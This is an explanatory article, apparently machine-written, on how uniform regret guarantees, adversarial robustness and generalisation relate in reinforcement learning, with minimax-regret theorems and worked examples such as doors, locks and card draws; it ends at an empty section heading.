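# How uniform performance, adversarial robustness and generalisation are related in learning agents

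## What do uniform performance, adversarial robustness and generalisation each require of an agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores the step. An agent that does well in training may still fail elsewhere, so researchers ask for more than a good training score. Some ask for a uniform guarantee, which is a single bound on the agent's shortfall that holds for every task in a stated class. Others ask for adversarial robustness, which means that the agent still performs well when an adversary with stated powers chooses part of what it faces. The most common demand in practice is generalisation, which is good performance on tasks outside the training sample.

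Uniform performance, adversarial robustness and generalisation sound similar, and the literature often treats one as a type of another. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) counts robust reinforcement learning, which optimises for the worst case, as a sub-problem of generalisation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) starts from the expected return over the environments an agent is likely to meet once deployed, which resembles a definition of generalisation. Distinguishing the three requires some notation.

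### Tasks, policies, return and regret

The usual model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

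Often the agent does not see the state directly. For example, a robot may have to work out where it is from a camera image. This is called partial observability, and it requires adding an observation function $O(x \mid s)$ to the model, which gives the probability of observing $x$ in state $s$. A single observation may not be enough to act on. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes the typical remedy, a recurrent neural network that carries forward a summary of past observations and actions.

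A task, written $\theta$, is one decision problem with its dynamics, observations and reward fully specified. A task class $\Theta$ is the set of tasks that a claim about the agent covers. Other authors call a task a "level", "context" or "environment". Kirk and colleagues use a contextual MDP, in which a context (such as a random seed or a list of physical parameters) fixes everything about the problem except the available actions, and stays the same until the episode ends. The agent may or may not observe the context. In one of their examples, patients react differently to the same treatment, so each patient is a task, and treating a new patient well is generalising to a new task.

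A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed so far. The return is the total reward it collects, usually with a discount: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35. Since the policy and the environment can both be random, comparisons use the expected return,

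$$V(\pi;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Regret is the shortfall of that figure from what the best policy for the same task would earn:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The comparison is demanding because $\pi'$ may be tailored to $\theta$, so an agent that cannot tell which task it faces incurs regret from not knowing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) removes this source of regret in its main results by assuming that the policy observes the task.

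A small example will serve throughout. A prize worth 1 lies behind the left door or the right door, and the other room is empty. That makes two tasks. A truthful sign shows where the prize is, and the agent may open one door. Four policies involve no randomness:

| Policy | Regret, prize on the left | Regret, prize on the right | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
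| Always open left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always open right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of the sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that follows the sign has zero regret on both tasks. It is not told the task directly, but its observation contains enough information to choose the best action.

### The three requirements as formulas

Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall that one is prepared to accept.

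| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Uniform guarantee | $\max_{\theta \in \Theta} G(\pi;\theta) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Adversarial robustness | $\max_{\xi \in \Xi} G(\pi;\xi) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Generalisation | $\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda_{\text{test}}}[G(\pi_n;\theta)] \le \varepsilon$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy that results from training on $n$ tasks drawn from $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ |

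The uniform guarantee involves no probabilities over tasks. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, motivate it with guidelines for treating two populations of patients when doctors cannot diagnose which population a patient belongs to. The treatment may change with the patient's reactions, but it must give a high chance of recovery in both populations, however rare one of them is.

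In the condition for adversarial robustness, $\xi$ is one complete way for the adversary to behave, and $\Xi$ is the set of all the ways that its powers permit. $G(\pi;\xi)$ compares $\pi$ with the best policy against $\xi$. The condition is incomplete until $\Xi$ is specified, and two papers that both claim robustness may use quite different sets. They may also use different measures of performance. Schott and colleagues, for example, state their worst-case objective in terms of return, whereas the table uses regret.

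A claim about generalisation concerns the training procedure as much as the policy, because $\pi_n$ depends on which tasks were sampled. Suppose that a learner at the two doors trains on five tasks, each equally likely to have the prize on the left or the right. The chance that all five have it on the same side is 1 in 16. If all five have it on the left, "always open left" makes no mistakes in training but has regret 1 on the task with the prize on the right, which the learner never saw. Theorems about generalisation therefore usually hold only with high probability over the sample.

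The two distributions, $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{test}}$, may be the same or different. In Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and tests it on the full distribution from which those levels came. The test can repeat a training level, but with so many levels this makes little difference. A robot that trains in simulation and then works in a real building faces a different distribution. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also uses separate training and evaluation distributions, over properties such as gravity and friction that the agent never observes directly. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test tasks, but as Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy with memory can still adjust its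 behaviour to what it has observed in the current task.

Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on training tasks minus the average return on test tasks. A small gap is a good sign only if the agent also scores well. Kirk and colleagues note that an agent acting at random does equally badly on both sets, so its gap is about zero. The gap also shrinks if the test tasks are easier. The condition in the table instead bounds regret on the test tasks, so a random agent cannot meet it by doing equally badly on both sets.

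Generalisation is judged on average performance partly because a stronger requirement can be impossible to meet. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier proof that, for a certain family of contextual MDPs, no learner can find an optimal policy for each individual task, and gives this as the reason to aim for a small generalisation gap instead.

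### Average and worst case

A policy can have low average regret and still fail completely on one task. Suppose there are 100 equally likely tasks, and a policy has zero regret on 99 of them and regret 1 on the last. Its mean regret is 0.01 and its maximum regret is 1, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it meets the average-case condition but fails the uniform guarantee as badly as any policy could. A tester who picks 20 of the 100 tasks at random will miss the bad one four times out of five. The mean also depends on how often each task comes up. If the last task comes up half the time, the policy's mean regret rises to 0.5, while its maximum regret stays at 1.

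The two standards can also lead to different choices when nothing fails outright. In Jiang's example, an ice-cream vendor must decide how much stock to order before knowing the weather. The table shows each order's profit in dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 (0) | 200 (300) | 150 (600) | 200 | 600 |
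| Medium | 200 (50) | 500 (0) | 500 (250) | 400 | 250 |
| Large | 100 (150) | 300 (200) | 750 (0) | 383 | 200 |

If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the medium order has the best average. The large order has the smallest worst-case regret, because it forgoes at most 200 dollars, on a warm day, whereas the medium order forgoes 250 on a hot one. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, but that regret can still be large. Here even the large order can leave a regret of 200, so a vendor who must commit to one of these orders cannot meet a uniform guarantee with $\varepsilon = 100$. A reliable weather forecast, like the sign at the two doors, would allow zero regret in every column.

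### The order of the quantifiers

Two statements about a task class are easy to confuse. In words, they are "for every task, some policy succeeds" and "some policy succeeds on every task". If success means an expected return of at least $\alpha$, they become

$$\forall \theta\ \exists \pi:\ V(\pi;\theta) \ge \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists \pi\ \forall \theta:\ V(\pi;\theta) \ge \alpha.$$

If a single policy succeeds on every task in a class, then each task has some policy that succeeds on it, but the converse is false. When success is measured by regret, the second claim is trivially true, because every task has a best policy, which by definition has zero regret on that task. All the difficulty of a uniform guarantee therefore lies in finding a single policy that succeeds on every task in the class.

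Raskin and Sankur give about the smallest example possible, which is the two-door problem without the sign. An agent chooses once between two actions, one of which reaches the target in the first environment and the other in the second. Each environment has a policy that succeeds with certainty, but no policy does so in both. The agent has to randomise to reach the target with probability 0.5 in each.

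An agent may sometimes be able to gather for itself the information that the sign provides. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) uses a card game in which a deck holds two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player must guess which card is the duplicate. Before guessing, the player may ask for as many random draws, with replacement, as it likes. If it draws once and guesses the card it sees, it is right with probability 2/3, whichever card is the duplicate. If it draws three times and guesses the card it sees most often, the probability rises to 20/27, about 0.74. More draws can bring the probability as close to 1 as the player wishes, but never to 1, because a misleading run of cards is always possible.

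For every $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on both decks, but no single policy does so for all $\varepsilon$, so the order of quantifiers matters for the tolerance too. Bordais and Raskin also allow a version in which, with some probability, a player who requests a draw must guess immediately. The player may then have to guess before collecting enough evidence, so a high success rate on both decks may be impossible.

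### What an adversary may control

The set $\Xi$ in the definition of adversarial robustness can contain very different powers. At the two doors they look like this:

- The task before play. The adversary puts the prize behind a door of its choice, the sign shows the truth, and the adversary does nothing more. Bordais and Raskin study this case under the name of universal semantics, and contrast it with a prior semantics in which chance draws the task from a fixed distribution.
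- The dynamics at each step. The adversary may jam a door, or carry the prize to the other room after the agent has read the sign. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works with a model of this kind, in which any transition function from a given set may apply at each time step.
- The observations. The adversary repaints the sign and leaves the prize where it is.
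- Another player. A rival hides the prize after studying which door the agent tends to open. Kirk and colleagues remark that one can describe co-players mathematically as part of the dynamics, though the methods for dealing with them tend to differ.

An adversary may also tamper with the agent's actions before they take effect. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two models of this from earlier work. In one, there is a fixed probability that a corrupted action replaces the agent's choice. In the other, the action that takes effect is a blend of the two, which suits actions such as the force a motor applies.

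As Schott and colleagues explain, a false observation leaves the true state unchanged and affects the future only if it changes what the agent does. For example, a repainted sign has no effect on an agent that always opens the left door. But a changed transition alters the state itself, and therefore what follows, even if the agent's decisions stay the same. Early damage from either can grow. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that perturbations compound over a sequence of actions, which does not happen when a system classifies one image at a time.

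A full description of the adversary also specifies what it knows and how much it can change. Schott and colleagues allow for an adversary that sees the true state and the agent's observation and action, but note that it could be restricted to partial information. A budget often limits the size of the changes. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) allows every transition distribution within a distance $\rho_T$ of the one in a nominal model of the environment, and sets a separate budget $\rho_R$ for rewards. If distance means the largest change in the probability of any event, a budget of 0.1 lets the adversary jam a working door one time in ten.

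The adversary's budget, which limits what it can change, is hard to set. An agent can learn nothing if the adversary can block both doors, and very little if the adversary can barely move a door handle. Schott and colleagues add that if the set of permitted changes is extremely large, training tends towards a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.

Many robust models let the adversary choose its change independently for each state-action pair. Researchers like this assumption, known as rectangularity, because it lets them compute the worst case one step at a time. Raskin and Sankur find the guarantees from a similar assumption, under which the environment chooses its behaviour afresh at each round, too pessimistic. Their reason is that an agent can learn about an unknown but fixed environment by acting in it, and a calculation that treats each round separately ignores that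 evidence.

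## When is succeeding on every task the same as withstanding an adversary and generalising?

The three requirements coincide when the adversary can only choose the task, and must do so before play begins. A policy with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every task in the class then withstands that adversary and generalises to any mixture of tasks from the class. The converse also holds.

### The worst mixture of tasks is a single task

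Suppose the class $\Theta$ is finite and the task comes from a distribution $\Lambda$ over it. The policy's mean regret is

$$G(\pi;\Lambda) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \Lambda(\theta)\, G(\pi;\theta).$$

This is linear in $\Lambda$, since each task contributes its regret in proportion to its probability. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so no distribution produces a mean regret above the regret on the worst single task. A distribution that puts all its probability on that task reaches the limit. Therefore

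$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} G(\pi;\theta).$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$, the policy has a uniform guarantee, and an adversary who knows the policy and picks the task can do at most $\varepsilon$ of damage. If the left-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$, the policy generalises to every test distribution over the class. The equation does not involve the training sample, so it holds whichever tasks the agent trained on.

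When a truthful sign shows which of two doors hides the prize, an agent that follows the sign has zero mean regret, however often the prize is on the left. An agent that always opens the left door has a mean regret equal to the probability that the prize is on the right.

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves the equality for MDPs when the permitted distributions include those that put all their probability on one task. Generalising to a more limited set of distributions is a weaker requirement than a uniform guarantee. For example, if the prize is on the right at most 10% of the time, whatever else may change, then "always open left" never has a mean regret above 0.1, even though it fails whenever the prize is on the right.

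In practice nobody finds the exact worst case, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the error. Suppose a search ends at a distribution where the policy's mean regret is at most $\varepsilon$, and no other distribution would raise it by more than $\eta$. Then regret is at most $\varepsilon + \eta$ on every task, though a tester rarely knows $\eta$.

### When the adversary has to commit first

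So far the adversary has known the policy, so it had no need to randomise. Suppose instead that it must announce a distribution over tasks and the agent's designer then picks the best policy for that distribution. This order cannot favour the adversary, but under certain conditions it costs the adversary nothing either. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps, that

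$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) = \max_{\Lambda} \min_{\pi} G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

The left-hand side is the best worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. The term $\min_\pi G(\pi;\Lambda)$ on the right is the Bayes regret, the lowest mean regret that a designer who knows the distribution can achieve. The least favourable prior is the distribution that maximises the Bayes regret.

The policies in this theorem may randomise and may remember everything that has happened in the task. With a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many deterministic rules that assign an action to each possible history. A policy that randomises along the way is equivalent to one that draws such a rule $d$ at the start, with probability $\sigma(d)$, and follows it to the end. Mean regret then becomes

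$$\sum_{d} \sum_{\theta} \sigma(d)\, \Lambda(\theta)\, G(d;\theta),$$

which is linear in the designer's probabilities and also in the adversary's. That makes the problem a finite zero-sum game, and the standard minimax theorem for such games gives the equality. Memory is needed because an agent that forgot its earlier actions could not, in general, keep following the rule that it drew.

The two doors without the sign, where the agent plays once, illustrate the theorem. If the agent opens the left door with probability $q$, its regret is $1-q$ when the prize is on the left and $q$ when it is on the right. The agent minimises the larger of these by choosing $q = 1/2$, which makes both equal 1/2. If the adversary instead commits first, putting the prize on the left with probability $p$, the agent's best reply is to open the likelier door, which leaves a regret equal to the smaller of $p$ and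 $1-p$. The adversary maximises this regret by choosing $p = 1/2$, which makes it 1/2 again.

The equality fails here without randomisation. Either deterministic choice has a worst-case regret of 1, but an adversary who commits first still cannot force a regret above 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the two sides generally differ when policies must be deterministic. Randomising still works if the adversary knows that the agent will toss a coin, but if the adversary can place the prize after seeing how the coin lands, worst-case regret goes back to 1.

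Kleine Buening and colleagues warn against using the theorem to find a minimax policy by optimising for the least favourable prior, because the resulting policy can still have a high worst-case regret. At the unsigned doors, the least favourable prior is even odds. Every policy then has a mean regret of 1/2, so "always open left" is a best reply, but its worst-case regret is 1. The prior therefore gives the value of the game, but more than one policy can be optimal for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with two randomly generated MDPs and five steps. At least two policies tied as best replies to the least favourable prior, and the minimax policy was a mixture of them, with the same regret in both MDPs. On sets of 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior.

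The same randomisation arises in medicine and economics, when someone must decide whether to treat a group of people and the data leave the direction of the effect uncertain. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that the minimax regret policy is deterministic if the bounds on the effect lie on the same side of zero, and randomises if they lie on opposite sides. If the effect could be anything from a loss of 1 to a gain of 3, treating with probability 3/4 limits regret to 3/4. In the best case, failing to treat a quarter of the time forgoes 3/4 of a unit, and in the worst case, treating three quarters of the time loses 3/4. A decision-maker who must treat everyone or no one should treat everyone, with a regret of up to 1.

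Without the sign, a tester interested in generalisation might prefer to compare the agent with the best single policy for the test distribution, which can exploit only the odds, rather than with a policy tailored to the prize's actual location. Under even odds, a coin toss does as well as the best single policy, although its regret against the tailored policy is 1/2. In the worst case the two standards agree, because the adversary can choose a distribution that leaves no uncertainty. If the prize is always on the left, for example, the best single policy always wins and the coin toss falls short by 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this worst-case agreement holds in general, because the shortfall from the best single policy is a convex function of $\Lambda$ and so also reaches its maximum at a single task.

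Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that a policy that observes the task comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under every task distribution if and only if its largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. When the policy does not observe the task, that minimum may be large, as it is with the unsigned doors, and then even the minimax regret policy falls well short of the best possible return under some distributions.

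Such a policy can still be hard to find. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a minimax regret policy for a finite set of MDPs is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. An optimal policy for a single discounted MDP, by contrast, can be computed in polynomial time. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, as a set of MDPs that has a zero-regret policy exactly when the puzzle has a solution. In a simple construction that illustrates the idea, each state stands for a true-or-false variable and each task for a clause that mentions three of them. In each task the agent visits the three states, chooses true or false in each, and succeeds if at least one choice satisfies the clause. Because the policy sees only the current state, it must give a variable the same value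 in every task, so succeeding on every task requires solving the puzzle.

The equality between the two orders of play is also less certain for infinite classes. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether it holds for some standard continuous families of priors. The first result, that no mixture of tasks is worse than the worst single task, still holds if "least upper bound" replaces "maximum".

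### From a good average to every task

Most evaluations measure average performance under one distribution. That still says something about individual tasks, because regret is never negative. If the mean regret is $\varepsilon$ and task $\theta$ has probability $p$, then the task's own contribution, $p\,G(\pi;\theta)$, cannot exceed the total. Hence

$$G(\pi;\theta) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

If an agent's mean regret is 0.01, its regret on a task that comes up half the time is at most 0.02. For a task that comes up once in a thousand times, the bound is 10, which is uninformative when regret on these tasks can be at most 1. With 100 equally likely tasks, the mean regret must be at most 0.0005 to guarantee, from the average alone, a regret of at most 0.05 on each task.

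The average alone cannot give a better bound, because a policy may have all its regret on one task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that learn the wrong goal. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the mazes with cheese elsewhere have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner can be within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return even if it fails in all of those mazes.

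The same reasoning applies when the distribution of tasks changes between training and testing. If no task is more than $c$ times as likely in testing as in training, then mean regret in testing is at most $c$ times mean regret in training. If testing includes a task that was absent from the training distribution, no finite $c$ exists and the bound fails.

The universal distribution gives every object $x$ that a computer program can output a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that under this distribution the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is of the same order as its worst-case running time. For example, the sorting algorithm Quicksort takes time proportional to $n \log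 n$ on average for a random list of $n$ items, but $n^2$ on some lists, typically those that are already sorted or nearly so. Sorted lists have short descriptions and therefore high universal probability, so Quicksort's average time under the universal distribution rises to the order of $n^2$.

Their proof works for any such algorithm because a short program can find the slowest input of a given length by trying them all. The slowest input therefore has a short description once the length is given, so it accounts for at least a fixed fraction of the universal probability of all inputs of that length, however long they are.

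Li and Vitanyi were concerned with running time and memory use, but much the same argument applies to regret. If a program of $L$ bits can specify both the policy and the task class, a slightly longer program can find the policy's worst task by search. That task has a universal probability of around $2^{-L}$, so a mean regret of $\varepsilon$ under the universal distribution implies a worst-case regret of at most about $2^L \varepsilon$. This bound is of little practical use, because the factor $2^L$ is already about a million when $L$ is only 20. The universal distribution is also impossible to compute exactly. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) studies a version that limits how long the describing program may run, and shows that, under an assumption about computational hardness, this version is universal among the distributions that a computer can sample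 from.

### Average return, worst return and worst regret

A designer who cannot find a policy with a small regret on every task still has to choose one. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares three rules from decision theory for making that choice. The first, which Dennis and colleagues trace to Laplace, treats all tasks as equally likely and maximises the average return. The second, maximin return, which they credit to Abraham Wald, selects the policy whose lowest return is highest. The third, minimax regret, comes from Leonard Savage. They also match each rule to a way of training agents, and their own method aims at minimax regret.

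Two small tables show how the rules differ. In both, a return of 75 or more is a success and a return of 0 or less is a failure. The first table has two tasks, and no policy can succeed on the second task.

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin return selects A, which never succeeds on any task, because A's return is one point higher than B's on a task where success is impossible. The other two rules select B.

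When one task is hopeless, every policy gets its lowest return there, so improving on other tasks doesn't raise it. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an extreme version of this objection, in which an adversary who wants a low return can choose a task where all rewards are zero. Regret on such a task is zero for every policy, so an adversary who wants high regret has no reason to choose it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw this happen when they trained agents in the cheese mazes against an adversary that looked for mazes with low returns. For most of their training distributions, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agents hardly ever received a reward and so had nothing to learn from.

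If the best achievable return is the same on every task, regret is a constant minus return, so maximin return and minimax regret select the same policies. The two doors are an example, because the best return there is always 1.

The second table from Dennis and colleagues is a problem for average return.

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
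| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Policy A succeeds on every task, but its average return is lower than that of each of the other five policies, which each fail completely on one task. No choice of task probabilities would give A the highest average. The average returns of B to F always have a mean of 80, so at least one of those policies beats A's 75. Minimax regret selects A, and so does maximin return in this example.

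Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret gets this right whenever success and failure are far enough apart. Let successful returns lie between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, and failing returns between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$. The condition is that the gap between the two ranges is wider than either range:

$$S_{\max} - S_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{\max} - F_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max}.$$

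If some policy succeeds on every task where success is possible, then any policy that minimises the largest regret does so too.

The proof compares each policy's regret with the gap between the success and failure ranges. A policy that succeeds on every solvable task has a regret smaller than the gap on every task, because it and the best policy both land in the success range if the task is solvable and in the failure range if it isn't, and both ranges are narrower than the gap. In the table above, the success range is 25 wide, the failure range is 1 wide and the gap is 75. A policy that fails on a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot be the minimiser.

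Without this condition, minimax regret can select a policy that fails a task even when another policy succeeds on every task. Suppose that the reward is always 50 for failure and between 60 and 100 for success, so the gap between failure and the lowest success is only 10. There are two tasks, and the highest possible reward is 100 on the first and 60 on the second. One policy gets 60 on both tasks, so it succeeds on both but has a regret of 40 on the first. Another policy gets 100 on the first task and 50 on the second. It fails the second task, but its regret there is only 10, so minimax regret selects it.

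The theorem also assumes that the designer chooses a single policy rather than a random mixture. An agent that picks one of B to F uniformly at random has an expected return of 80 on every task. Its largest regret is 20, lower than A's 25, so a designer who may randomise should prefer the mixture under minimax regret, even though it fails one time in five on every task. The minimax theorem gives the same figure, because when the tasks are equally likely the best average return is 80, while a policy tailored to each task earns 100. Whether the mixture counts as success depends on whether one cares about the expected return or about each attempt.

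One drawback of minimax regret is that adding a policy can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new policy is not chosen. Suppose policy P earns 6 and 3 on two tasks, and policy Q earns 2 and 5. P's largest regret is 2 and Q's is 4, so P is chosen. Adding a third policy that earns 0 and 9 raises the best score on the second task to 9. P's largest regret then rises to 6 while Q's stays at 4, so the choice switches to Q. The new policy's largest regret is also 6, so it is not chosen. A regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policies the comparison allows.

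### What the equivalence assumes

The proof covers only the tasks in the class. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for choosing public policies, describes a similar limit in that field. Minimax regret has been the most widely used approach in theoretical work there since a 2004 paper by the economist Charles Manski. The usual theory considers the worst possible population, but assumes that the policy will apply to the same population that was studied. A treatment rule with a strong worst-case guarantee may therefore do badly when a government introduces it in another region.

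The task must also stay fixed once play begins. In the signed-doors example, zero regret on both tasks does not protect the agent against a rival who moves the prize after the agent has read the sign. The averaging argument would still hold if we treated every complete plan of such a rival as a separate task, but that class of tasks would be much larger, and a guarantee for the original two would not extend to it.

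Finally, the agent must observe what the task specifies. A task includes its observations, so a false sign creates a new task even if the prize has not moved. If a designer added the two tasks with false signs to the class, the sign would carry no reliable information, and the best achievable worst-case regret would rise from 0 to 1/2.

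## When can no agent succeed on every task?

Without the sign, an agent that chooses between the two doors only once cannot get its worst-case regret below 1/2. In a longer game, the agent can find out where the prize is and make up for a wrong first choice, but only if it can undo that choice.

### Doors that lock

Suppose the agent has $T$ steps, the room with the prize gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other room gives nothing, and each door locks permanently behind the agent. Choosing a door by coin toss still gives the smallest worst-case regret, which is now $T/2$. Waiting outside only loses reward, because the agent can't learn there which task it faces. Minimax regret is therefore half of the attainable reward for every $T$, and discounting doesn't change this proportion.

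Either task would be trivial for an agent that knew which one it faced. The agent cannot tell in time, so no policy can avoid regret on both tasks, and in this sense the regret is irreducible. This is also a problem for methods that train agents on the tasks with the highest regret, since agents learn nothing from more practice at these doors. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an earlier version of the example in which one action leads to heaven, with the highest reward for ever, and the other to hell, with the lowest. They conclude that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in general.

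Irreducible regret depends on what the agent can find out before it commits. If a sign outside the doors is right 90% of the time, an agent that follows it has a regret of $T/10$ on both tasks, and no policy has a smaller worst-case regret. In the card game, the player can make the regret as small as they like by asking for enough draws before guessing.

Now suppose that the agent can leave the wrong room for the other one, and that it loses $c$ steps of reward in total if its first choice is wrong. An agent that picks a door at random and switches if the room is empty has an expected regret of $c/2$ on each task, or $c/(2T)$ per step. With $c = 10$, that is 0.05 per step over 100 steps and 0.0005 over 10,000. Regret per step falls in proportion to $1/T$ as long as $T$ is larger than $c$. If $T$ is smaller than $c$, the agent gains nothing by going back, so its regret is the same as if the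 door were locked.

Under geometric discounting, a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1 plays the same role as a long lifetime. A wrong first choice loses a fraction $1-\gamma^c$ of the attainable return, and a random choice loses half of that on average. For $c = 10$, the expected loss from a random choice is about 33% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.5% at $\gamma = 0.999$.

The same reasoning applies to larger problems. If an agent can get from any state to any other, it can recover from any mistake, and in a given MDP with finitely many states the expected reward lost while recovering doesn't grow with $T$. Theorems that guarantee vanishing regret per step therefore usually assume that every state can be reached from every other. This assumption is one form of ergodicity, which authors define in slightly different ways. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments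 based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) uses a weak version, requiring only that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Other authors require this of every policy.

### Success without a deadline

A uniform guarantee can also fail when every mistake is harmless. For example, an agent may have to open a combination lock whose code has $k$ binary digits. It can try one code per step, a wrong code has no consequences, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step once the lock is open. Opening the lock can take up to $2^k$ tries, or 34 years for a 30-digit code at one try per second.

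Let the task class contain every binary code of every length. An agent can try both one-digit codes, then all four two-digit codes, and so on. It opens any lock with $k$ digits in fewer than $2^{k+1}$ tries, so its regret per step tends to zero on each lock. But no fixed number of steps is enough for every lock. In $T$ steps the agent can try at most $T$ of the $2^k$ codes of length $k$, so even if it randomises, its chance of success is at most $T/2^k$ for at least one of those codes. For any fixed $T$, that chance is close to zero when $k is large enough.

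Write $G_T(\pi;\theta)$ for regret over the first $T$ steps. The two claims are

$$\forall \theta:\ \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{G_T(\pi;\theta)}{T} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\ \sup_{\theta\in\Theta} \frac{G_T(\pi;\theta)}{T} = 0.$$

The claim on the left is pointwise, because the time the agent needs may depend on the task, while the claim on the right is uniform. The pointwise claim is true for the locks, but the uniform claim is false because the worst-case regret per step is 1 at every $T$. In a finite class, the pointwise claim implies the uniform one, because the agent can run for as long as the slowest task requires, though that may be far too long to be useful.

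### Why structure matters

The locks are hard because a failed attempt rules out one code and reveals nothing else. If a lock clicked whenever a digit was right, the agent could find the digits one at a time, and 30 digits would take at most 60 tries.

No-free-lunch theorems concern classes in which experience is even less informative. Suppose that each of three doors may or may not hide a prize worth 1, which gives eight possible arrangements, and that the agent opens two of them. Its average reward over the eight arrangements is 1 whichever doors it chooses, because whatever it finds behind the first door, half of the arrangements still possible have a prize behind each unopened door. A policy that does better than another on some arrangements must therefore do worse on others by the same total amount.

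This argument holds only if all eight arrangements are in the class and have equal weight. If the class instead contains only two arrangements, one with prizes behind doors 1 and 2 and the other with a single prize behind door 3, the agent can open door 1 first, then door 2 if it found a prize and door 3 if it didn't. It has zero regret on both tasks, whereas an agent that always opens doors 1 and 2 gets nothing in the second arrangement. So no-free-lunch results rule out a best learner only for classes where the past carries no information about untried actions. Hutter remarks that a class with every possible environment leads at best to negative results. He suggests assuming that the environment has some structure that a program can describe, and giving more prior weight to simpler environments.

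### One learner for a large class

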